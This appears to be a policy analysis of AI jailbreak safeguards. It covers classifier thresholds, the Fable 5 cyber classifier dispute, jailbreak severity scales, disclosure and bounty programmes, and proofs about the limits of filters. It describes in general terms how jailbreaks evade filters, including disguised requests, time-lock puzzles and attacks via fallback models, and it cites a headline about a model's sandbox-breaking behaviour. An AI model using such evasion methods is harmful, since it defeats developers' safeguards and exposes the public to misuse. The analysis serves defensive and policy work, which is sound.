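Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 relied on what it calls a safety margin. A classifier in effect scores how risky a request looks, and the developer chooses the score at which the classifier blocks it. Anthropic sets that threshold low enough to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and it made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

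Suppose a model receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and the developer can choose between two thresholds.

| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests missed | 50 (5%) | 10 (1%) |
| Harmless requests blocked | 4,995 (0.5%) | 29,970 (3%) |
| Harmful share of all blocked requests | 16% | 3% |

The strict threshold stops 40 more harmful requests and blocks 24,975 more harmless ones, about 624 for each extra harmful one. Blocking that many would be unjustified if the 40 requests were for spam, but perhaps justified if they were for help attacking a power grid. As with Onitiju and Vakilinia's detector, the ratio is high because harmful requests are rare.

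A margin also makes jailbreaking harder. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 100 and a plainly harmful request gets 90. A disguise that lowers its score to 60 would get it past a threshold of 70 but not one of 40. However, a disguise that makes the request look entirely innocent would get it past both, so widening the margin gives little protection against the best attacks.

A wider margin makes trivial jailbreaks easier to find. With the threshold at 40, a harmless request that scores 45 needs only a slight rewording to get through. Someone can then truthfully report bypassing the safeguards, even though the developer would ideally have allowed the answer. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, and placed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June in that category. It considers these less serious than narrow jailbreaks that unlock something dangerous, and much less serious than universal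 ones.

### The four classes of cyber request

Once Fable 5 was back, Anthropic published the rules its cyber classifiers were meant to apply and a first draft of a scale for rating jailbreaks. The rules sort requests into four classes.

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
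| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, investigating an attack | Allow, apart from false positives |

The prohibited class covers work that helps attackers far more than defenders, even though defenders do some of it too. In the high-risk class, whether the work is a crime often depends on authorisation. A penetration tester breaks into a company's network with the company's permission, but a classifier cannot confirm that permission from the text, so Anthropic blocks such requests from everyone.

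Vulnerability finding falls into two classes, depending on how hard the flaw is to find. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find bugs that many other models could find, because defenders benefit from fixing them, but not bugs that only a Mythos-class model could find. The boundary between the classes shifts as other models improve. It is also hard for a filter to enforce, because a request to check code for flaws looks the same whether the code contains an easy flaw, a hard one or none. The filter may have to wait for the model's answer and then assess whether a weaker model could have produced it.

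The Amazon technique exploited this ambiguity. Anthropic says it resembled a benign request for secure coding, and that the flaws it revealed belonged to the low-risk class. The exploit demonstration is harder to describe as "routine defensive cybersecurity work", Anthropic's phrase for everything the technique unlocked. Anthropic puts writing exploits in the high-risk class and says it blocks models from generating them automatically. Much weaker models could have produced this exploit, so the harm was probably slight, but the safeguards should have stopped it.

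### The new classifier

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the behaviour described in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

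The 99 per cent figure applies to one technique that Anthropic already knew about when it built the fix, so it is weak evidence of how well the filter would block a new attack. The same limitation applies to the zero that OpenAI reported after repairing GPT-5.6 against its own best jailbreak. Anthropic admits that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more.

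The only outside assessment is second-hand. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. Such a high opinion of the old safeguards would be hard to reconcile with the claim that Amazon had unlocked the model's full cyber abilities. But the remark is weak evidence without CAISI's own account of what it tested and how often its attacks succeeded.

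When a request uses the Amazon technique, Fable 5 now passes it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just listed among the models that could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, but if Anthropic's account is right, the new classifier can't have denied attackers much. It also sent ordinary programmers to a weaker model more often. The fix makes much more sense if the officials were right and the technique also worked on harder targets.

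### Falling back to a weaker model

When a filter passes flagged questions to a weaker model, a user whose harmless question triggers it still gets an answer, usually a good one. The developer can therefore set a wider safety margin than if every false positive ended in a refusal. An attacker loses the abilities that only the stronger model has, so the protection depends on how much more capable that model is than the weaker one.

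The fallback model can also be the easier one to attack. The developer paddo (2026) noticed in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1, the next version, ran on the fallback model.

Because Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, comparing their scores gives an unusually direct measure of how much the filters reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent. paddo attributes the difference to cyber safeguards interrupting tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Some of the 5.1-point difference could be chance variation between runs, but Anthropic says the interventions probably lowered Fable's benchmark scores.

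### Anthropic's commitments to the government

When the controls ended, Anthropic also made four commitments to the US government:

- to give designated agencies earlier access to new models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help with the testing;
- to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share its new safeguards so that they can test them independently;
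- to set up teams for joint security research and provide computing power for government testing;
- to help develop a voluntary security and evaluation standard for all leading developers.

The second commitment addresses the June dispute most directly, because the two sides had no agreed way to share evidence about the jailbreak they were arguing over. Early access is not entirely new, since Anthropic says the government had already helped red-team Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and that did not prevent the dispute. All four commitments are promises by one company, and Anthropic itself argued that the rules should become law and apply equally to every frontier developer.

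### Narrowing the filters

Over the following months, Anthropic reduced the number of harmless requests it blocked, starting with biology, where the launch filters were least precise. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), posted on 7 August, explains that the company knowingly launched with almost all biology queries blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's constitution to include detailed exceptions for harmless uses, consulted experts and retrained the classifier.

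Biology fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent. If the new classifier still catches everything dangerous that the old one caught, at least that share of the earlier fallbacks was unnecessary. Fable now answers questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gives neither a detection rate nor results from jailbreak attempts.

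Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September with changes to the cyber filters. It said in *Made with Fable 5.1* that users of Claude Code, its coding tool, could expect about 60 per cent fewer cyber interventions per session than with Fable 5. The company had commercial reasons to hurry. Joseph Perla, whose firm routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

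Only part of that 60 per cent reflects a more accurate classifier. Anthropic also changed the rules to let any customer use Fable to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them or search compiled programs for flaws. This change came less than three months after the government restricted Fable 5 over a technique for making it find vulnerabilities. The 60 per cent is also measured against the filters that Fable 5.1 replaced. Anthropic had said in June that its new classifier would flag more harmless coding requests, so some of the improvement may have only reversed that increase.

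Two outside organisations tested the Fable 5.1 safeguards, and Gray Swan ran automated attacks on them. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Critical is the top level of its draft severity scale, so this result does not rule out serious jailbreaks one level down.

### Whether Fable 5.2 is as robust

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, again as a restricted version of a Mythos model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that, in early testing across three Anthropic products, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60 per cent in cybersecurity and 40 per cent in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

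The fall in blocks is credible, since Anthropic can count them directly and customers would notice if the figure were badly wrong. But it provides almost no evidence about robustness. In the invented example, the strict threshold blocks 30,960 requests, of which only 990 are harmful. A 55 per cent cut leaves 13,932 blocks. The improved classifier could reach that total by blocking the same 990 harmful requests and 12,942 harmless ones. It could also reach it by blocking only 495 harmful requests and 13,437 harmless ones, in which case the number of harmful requests getting through would have risen from 10 to 505.

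A classifier can block fewer requests and remain equally robust. Moving its threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while better training can reduce both. Fable 5 also started with such a wide safety margin that many of its blocks were probably easy to remove without exposing anything dangerous.

The outside evidence includes no direct test of the claim. AISI, the evaluation organisation METR and Frontier Design examined Fable 5.2's underlying model before release, but Help Net Security mentions their work in connection with the model's own unsafe behaviour and does not report that they attacked Fable's classifiers. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, read the system card and noticed some decline in its safeguard and harmlessness measures. He was not worried, and suspected that the model was often right and the grading rubric wrong.

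Equal robustness would also not mean equal risk, because a jailbreak that fully unlocked Fable 5.2 would give an attacker the abilities of Mythos 5.2. That model rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 known vulnerabilities in Anthropic's benchmark. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in scans of Mozilla's code. To support its claim, Anthropic would need to publish how often the old and new classifiers each miss harmful requests from the same set, and how long equally skilled attackers take to break each classifier.

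## Rating and reporting jailbreaks

FAR.AI counted 448 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, while a single reported jailbreak led to Claude Fable 5 being taken off the market. A count gives every jailbreak equal weight, whether it produces a clumsy scam email or a working attack on a power grid. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) similarly criticises tests of hacking ability. A test in which a model completes a dangerous task reveals a hazard, but a risk assessment must also estimate how often harm would follow and how severe it would be.

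For nearly two decades, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) has rated individual software security flaws from 0 to 10, so that software companies, their customers and regulators can discuss how serious a flaw is in the same terms. AI developers are now trying to build an equivalent for jailbreaks.

### Anthropic's draft scale

In early July 2026, just after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a first draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each one to be several times more serious than the level below. A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes:

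- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. Output that only an expert could sort into good and bad scores lower.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
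- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort, and how little skill with language models, it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

The total of the four scores sets a provisional level, which Anthropic can raise but not lower. It might raise the level if a single output is dangerous in itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, or if no fix will be available soon. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however widely it works. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks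 gets CJS-4, and a database attack of the kind found in common tutorials gets CJS-0.

Adding the scores makes sense if each point represents a multiplication of the danger. Suppose the danger is the product of four factors, one per axis, and each point triples its factor. With axis scores *g*, *b*, *w* and *d*,

danger ∝ 3<sup>*g* + *b* + *w* + *d*</sup>,

so each extra point in the total triples the danger, whichever axis it comes from.

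However, when scores are added, a high score on one axis can make up for a low score on another. If all four axes run from 0 to 4, a famous, easy-to-use trick that gives attackers a little help with many tasks could score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A secret technique that gives expert-level help with just as many tasks, but takes some skill to use, could score 4 + 4 + 2 + 0 = 10. Ranking the famous trick higher may be right for a developer deciding what to fix this week, but it would mislead an official who wants to know how much damage attackers could do with each.

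Ratings also change over time, because the capability gain depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic would rate a jailbreak as severe if it had got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could. It would give a CJS-0 rating to a jailbreak that gets a present-day model to do the same, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

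A rating is therefore incomplete without a date and a list of the tools the rater used for comparison. A rating can also fall without the world becoming safer. If a rival company releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, the rating of a jailbreak that unlocks the same ability in a well-defended model drops to zero, even though attackers now have more help. Comparing against tools that keep improving can also hide gradual change. If each new model is only slightly ahead of existing tools, each jailbreak gets a low score for capability gain, even if the advance over several years is large.

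### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers only cyber jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime. Raters score four components from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure how severe a jailbreak is, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely someone is to use it.

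| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | Similar cyberattack capability to a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and cannot be adapted | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to keep steering the model | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
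| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The rater adds the severity and likelihood scores to reach a final rating between low and critical. Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. For example, a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic adds little to an attacker's capabilities, because criminals already sell that service. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with a score of zero can still be harmful, but that ordinary measures, such as the platform's usage policies and standard software ratings, should deal with it.

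Suppose a researcher with a privileged testing account finds a prompt that makes a model search one company's database software for flaws as well as it could without safeguards. The prompt works on nothing else, a novice could use it, and the researcher tells only the developer. It scores 3 for capability gain and 0 for scope, so its severity is 3 out of 6. It scores 3 for deployment and 0 for discovery, so its likelihood is also 3 out of 6. If someone then posts the prompt online, the discovery score rises to 3 and likelihood rises to 6. If a free scanner that finds the same flaws comes out a year later, the capability gain score falls to 0. The ceiling then lowers the whole rating, even though the prompt is still public and easy to use.

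The framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft. Even its division into severity and likelihood is mostly a new label for a distinction Anthropic had already made between what a jailbreak gives an attacker and how quickly it could become a real-world problem. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, though Tom's Hardware could not confirm that it helped write the new version.

The Forum's more important change was to make capability gain constrain the other axes at every level, whereas in Anthropic's draft it overrides them only when it is zero. This should make it harder for a well-known jailbreak of little use to outrank a secret one that gives expert-level help.

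Anthropic and the Forum also define the top score for capability gain differently. Anthropic's depends on how much the output would help an expert, whereas the Forum's depends on how close the jailbroken model comes to one without safeguards. The Forum's test is easier to run because a developer can give both versions the same tasks, as OpenAI did when it measured a jailbroken GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym. But a jailbreak could fully unlock a model that is only slightly better than existing tools. That jailbreak would score 3 when compared with the unguarded model and perhaps 1 when compared with those tools. The Forum needs to settle which comparison decides the score, especially since a 3 also sets a high floor.

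The top score for scope, 3, is easy to reach. A jailbreak that works for two unrelated kinds of attack gets the same score as one that works for 20.

### Who sets the baseline

Both schemes depend on a baseline, which is a judgement about what attackers can already do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question that might benefit from common practice across the industry. Anthropic's draft gives examples of existing tools, such as scanners and public exploit frameworks. It doesn't assign anyone to maintain a list of what those tools can do, so in practice whoever scores the jailbreak also chooses the baseline.

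That choice can decide the result. Anthropic found that weaker models could reproduce everything in the Amazon report on Fable 5, which would put the capability gain at zero. US officials believed the technique unlocked far more, which would put the gain near the top of the scale. A shared scale would have made clear that the two sides disagreed mainly about capability gain, though it would not have settled the dispute.

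A rater also has to decide whether illegal services count as existing tools. Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum's baseline includes the black market. That baseline is realistic for a criminal group with money and contacts, but it understates the gain to a teenager with neither. If a baseline counted models that are easy to jailbreak, one company's weak safeguards would lower the severity ratings of every other company's jailbreaks.

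*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that a claim about added capability specify which bottleneck the model removes and how this changes speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. The claim should also state what human work and physical constraints remain, and whether defenders gain as well. Raters who wrote all this down might still disagree, but other people could see why.

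### Whether raters would agree

The Forum plans to test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks, and Anthropic's draft reports no trial in which several people scored the same jailbreak. Evidence from a related task gives reason to doubt that raters would agree. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would help attackers in one scenario. They gave estimates before and after a discussion, and their confidence varied greatly. Scoring a known jailbreak from 0 to 3 is easier than estimating probabilities, so raters might agree more often, but that needs testing.

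Small disagreements between raters can add up to a different severity level. Suppose each of Anthropic's four axes runs from 0 to 4, and the five levels divide the 17 possible totals about equally. If one rater scores a jailbreak one point higher than another on every axis, their totals differ by four and they choose different levels. Each level is several times more serious than the one below, so the raters would disagree widely about how serious the jailbreak is.

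An older system avoids much of this by scoring things that people can count. 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI, describes it in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*. Let *V* be the share of tested companies whose models the jailbreak affects, *M* the share of tested models, *R* the share of forbidden subjects to which it can be adapted, and *F* the average quality of the answers. Then

score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*R* + 0.3*F*).

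0DIN gives the example of a jailbreak that scores 6.95. It works on models from three of five companies, on seven of ten models and on two of three subjects, and its answers are rated 80 per cent for quality. Anyone with access to the same models could check most of the inputs to that score. By March 2026, 0DIN was using the system to sort hundreds of submissions a month.

The formula contains no measure of capability gain, so it can't distinguish dangerous help from help that anyone could find in a library. Suppose a jailbreak completely unlocks the most capable model in the world, on every subject, but works on no other model. With the same five companies and ten models, it scores 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 6.65, less than 0DIN's example. 0DIN also leaves out role-play attacks, because their variations are endless, and excludes some permissive models from certain subjects because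 they would distort the results. These choices are reasonable for a bounty programme, which has to treat submissions consistently. The newer schemes measure something more relevant to danger, but it is much harder to measure consistently.

### Biology

Capability gain is easier to check in cybersecurity than in biology. A rater can give the same code to a jailbroken model and a public scanner, then compare the flaws they find. Raters cannot safely compare two sets of instructions for making a virus by following them. CSIS points out that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce an advanced laboratory. Anthropic's trial with novices was too small for firm conclusions, even though it assessed only one jailbreak.

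Ease of weaponisation would also need a new definition. Anthropic's draft uses it to measure how much skill with language models an attacker needs, because in cybersecurity the model can often carry out much of the attack itself. In biology, an attacker with a perfect jailbreak would still have to obtain materials and do laboratory work.

The moving baseline may be the part of the scale least suited to biology. Once scanners could detect Log4Shell, defenders could use them to find and repair vulnerable systems, so it was reasonable for the rating to fall. If dangerous biological knowledge becomes widely available, later jailbreaks that reveal it will also score zero for capability gain, but the human body can't be patched like software. A biological scale would have to rate separately whether a jailbreak adds anything new and how dangerous the information remains.

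### What a single number leaves out

Experience with CVSS suggests that people will use a severity score for more than it can support. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in a security newsletter, cites research in which choosing flaws to fix by CVSS score alone worked no better than choosing at random. The score does not account for whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since replaced repair deadlines based on CVSS with a decision procedure that takes more context into account.

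Jailbreak ratings have the same gap. A technique that may produce only embarrassing text on a customer-service chatbot could do serious damage through an agent that controls a company's servers. Kumari reports that Microsoft judges an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, and not by the technique alone. A developer cannot know every setting in which customers use its model, so it is reasonable for its rating to leave out the setting. Customers would then need to add their own assessment, but Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, because most never did so for CVSS.

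Resilient Cyber favours moving the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit. OWASP is already developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which had reached version 0.8. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and so has an interest in its adoption, but the argument for an independent body does not depend on choosing OWASP.

### Developers as judges of their own products

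A developer that rates jailbreaks of its own model has an incentive to rate them low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, point out that companies like to advertise how well their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason not to accept that someone found a universal jailbreak. They also complain that companies use different and often unpublished criteria, so a flaw that one company treats as top severity may be of little interest to another.

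Anthropic's rule that a level can rise but never fall offers limited protection against underrating, because the company also chooses the axis scores that set the provisional level. It can keep a rating down without breaking the rule by giving a low score for capability gain. Publishing the criteria helps more, because outside experts can then challenge particular scores.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and these decisions would appear in published statistics. The conflict of interest would remain, but the public could see if a company regularly overruled the experts.

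### How researchers report jailbreaks

A rating is useful only if someone tells the developer about the jailbreak. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that offered any concrete way to do this in August 2026. Both run bug bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A researcher has to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit the work for grading against criteria the company keeps private. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them.

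Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 very differently. Anyone can report one through the platform HackerOne without signing a non-disclosure agreement, though Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. Researchers can publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic, and they can report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reason that the risk from biological weapons is no less severe, so they attribute the difference to outside pressure after the government's order.

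The stated policies of Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, which let users complain about an answer but not describe the method that produced it. SpaceXAI gives an email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. One email can't show how SpaceXAI handles reports in general.

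Confidentiality helps keep criminals from using a jailbreak before the developer fixes it. But these agreements have no end date and may not allow a researcher to warn other companies. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models might then be fixed by only one of them. Strict terms may also discourage people from reporting. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that many jailbreakers simply publish on social media, where everyone learns of the technique at once.

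Companies can privately share what they learn. The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement between its members in March 2025, and its *Publications* page lists a progress update from February 2026 and a brief on incident reporting from May 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members use the agreement. The agreement does not bind companies outside the Forum or give independent researchers anywhere to send a report.

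### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to immediately make bounties year-round, extend them to all the most dangerous subjects, and publish their grading criteria. Non-disclosure agreements would still protect full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could inform governments and other affected companies straight away, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period.

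For the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house. It would check the identity of people who submit jailbreaks, grade each submission on a common scale, and notify every affected company and relevant government bodies at the same time. The companies would have a limited period to repair their safeguards before the researcher could publish. The companies would also fund the rewards. The clearing house would publish how many jailbreaks it received, how severe they were and how long each company took to fix them.

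Jailbreak reporting could follow the example of the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, a coalition of university researchers introduced FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's process. The tool is at an early stage and depends on AI companies choosing to respond.

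The case for a common reporting channel is strong, but jailbreaks are not quite like software bugs. Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Earlier tests partly support both sides. Anthropic rebuilt a classifier in less than an hour, but AISI kept finding new jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 after OpenAI fixed earlier ones. Even a general description of a fixed jailbreak could therefore help an attacker find a related one, so the clearing house would need to judge how much detail it could safely share in each case.

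Open-weight models are harder to handle because a developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. For those models, a waiting period before publication would give customers time to add their own filters but would never make the technique safe to publish. The clearing house would also be an attractive target for thieves because it would hold a collection of working jailbreaks.

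### What European law requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate these models with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. Providers must also conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. The article does not list attacks to test or set a pass mark or severity scale.

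Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories commit to a written safety and security framework and to safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, including jailbreaking. METR's (2025) example framework, based mainly on the code, separates identifying a risk from analysing it. A severity rating would be most useful in the analysis.

Article 55 also requires providers to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A jailbreak that a researcher finds before anyone misuses it would generally not qualify, so this duty does not fill the gap that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe.

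## The NIST proof that some prompt always gets through, and the aim of raising the cost

Schemes for reporting jailbreaks are based on the assumption that people will keep finding them. In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that some jailbreak will always exist. The proof is by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, and appears in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), which *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026. Vassilev concludes that for any finite set of guardrails, meaning safeguards of every kind, there is a prompt that defeats them.

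That conclusion is consistent with what testers have found so far, but the proof does not establish it. The theorem is about which statements can be proved from a set of rules. Vassilev asserts the step from there to a working jailbreak without deriving it.

### The argument from Gödel

In 1931, the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent, finite set of rules for proving statements about arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses a 1974 version by Gregory Chaitin about the length of computer programs. A short program can print a million copies of the letter A, but a text with no pattern needs a program about as long as the text.

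Vassilev assumes that prompts are strings of text of any length, that a policy blocks some of them, and that everything an AI system does is computation. A checker is a program that accepts a statement only if it receives a valid proof. The argument then has five steps:

1. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a large number *n*. Only finitely many programs are *n* bits long or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt. So for infinitely many blocked prompts, it is true that no program of *n* bits or fewer prints them.
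3. Write a search program that goes through every blocked prompt and every possible proof, shortest first. When the checker accepts a proof that no program of *n* bits or fewer prints a certain prompt, the search program prints that prompt and stops.
4. The search program is short. The only part that grows with *n* is the number *n* itself, and even one million takes only 20 bits to write down. If *n* is large enough, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits.
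5. If the search program ever printed a prompt, it would be a program of fewer than *n* bits that prints it, just after the checker had accepted a proof that none exists. The search program therefore never prints anything. The checker cannot prove the statement for any prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

Vassilev infers from this that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy. But the policy already blocks the prompts used in the argument. The checker cannot prove how long a program has to be to print them, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing that.

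### Where usefulness comes in

The theorem can apply to a system that no prompt can jailbreak. For example, it applies to a system that refuses everything, because that system blocks infinitely many prompts. A system that answers a fixed list of 100 harmless questions and refuses all others is just as safe and slightly more useful.

Vassilev mentions usefulness only when defining alignment as processing acceptable prompts and blocking undesirable ones, and the proof never uses the requirement to process acceptable prompts. With that requirement, the argument could support the more modest claim that incompleteness limits how useful a perfectly safe system can be, rather than making perfect safety impossible. For example, a filter that lets a prompt through only when it can prove the prompt harmless would block every harmful prompt, but it would also refuse any harmless prompt for which it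 has no proof.

Other researchers have proved limits that do depend on usefulness. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) require a prompt filter to accept innocent prompts with high probability, to rule out a filter that rejects everything. They also assume that the filter runs much faster than the model it protects. Their attacker hides a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but the filter is too fast to solve it and cannot tell it from an innocent prompt, so it has to let both through.

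This proof is much closer to a real jailbreak, because attackers already use ciphers that a large model can read and a small filter cannot. However, it shows only that some models cannot be protected this way, and Ball and colleagues accept that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. Their separate proof about output filters covers cases where harm is hard to recognise even in the finished answer. They note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their results also concern filters outside the model, so they do not directly cover probes that read its internal activity.

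Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, studied defences that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. They proved that no such defence can at once give similar prompts similar rewrites, leave safe prompts unchanged, and make every result safe. In a simple case, each prompt has a danger score between 0 and 1, and any score below 0.5 is safe. The defence leaves prompts at 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. If similar prompts get similar rewrites, it must also leave the prompt at exactly 0.5 unchanged, which is not safe.

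Letting through a prompt exactly on the boundary is not a serious failure. To show that clearly unsafe prompts also get through, Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that danger rises faster near the boundary than the rewriting can reduce it. The theorem does not apply to a defence that turns every prompt into the same harmless one, but such a defence is not useful. It also does not cover classifiers that simply block, output filters, combinations of defences or human review, which make up most of the layered defences that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

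### Classifiers, identity checks and missing knowledge

Vassilev applies the result to learned classifiers as well as written rules. The theorem does cover classifiers if prompt length is unlimited, because a classifier with fixed weights is a finite program. Retraining it produces another finite program, so the theorem still applies.

Vassilev's version of the theorem for real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length, has a problem with large classifiers. The search program looks only among blocked prompts, so it has to contain the filter that identifies them. If the filter has a billion 16-bit weights, it takes up 16 billion bits. If the longest prompt is a million tokens, or about 32 million bits, a program not much longer than that can print any prompt by simply containing it. The contradiction in the last step then can't be reached, because *n* would have to be both above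 16 billion, so that the search program is shorter than *n*, and below about 32 million, so that some prompts have no program that short. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied when short programs can print every blocked prompt, since the checker then can't prove the statement. But the statement is false in that case, so the checker has not failed to prove something true.

Vassilev also lists role-based access control among the guardrails. A control that checks a customer's identity before accepting any text does not evaluate the prompt, so no wording can defeat it. An attacker would have to steal a login or fake an identity, and the theorem has no bearing on how hard that is.

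The result also doesn't apply to a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge, since Vassilev limits it to systems that contain the information an attacker wants. Developers can try to keep that knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that this worked selectively in open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it.

### From existence to cost

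Vassilev's conclusion, even if right, is only that a successful prompt exists. Vassilev stresses that the proof gives attackers no method for finding one. It also does not indicate how many such prompts there are or how long they might be. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 1,000-token prompts has about 4,700 digits, so neither a developer nor an attacker can try them all. If the prompts that work are rare enough and have nothing in common that would guide a search, the system could be secure in practice.

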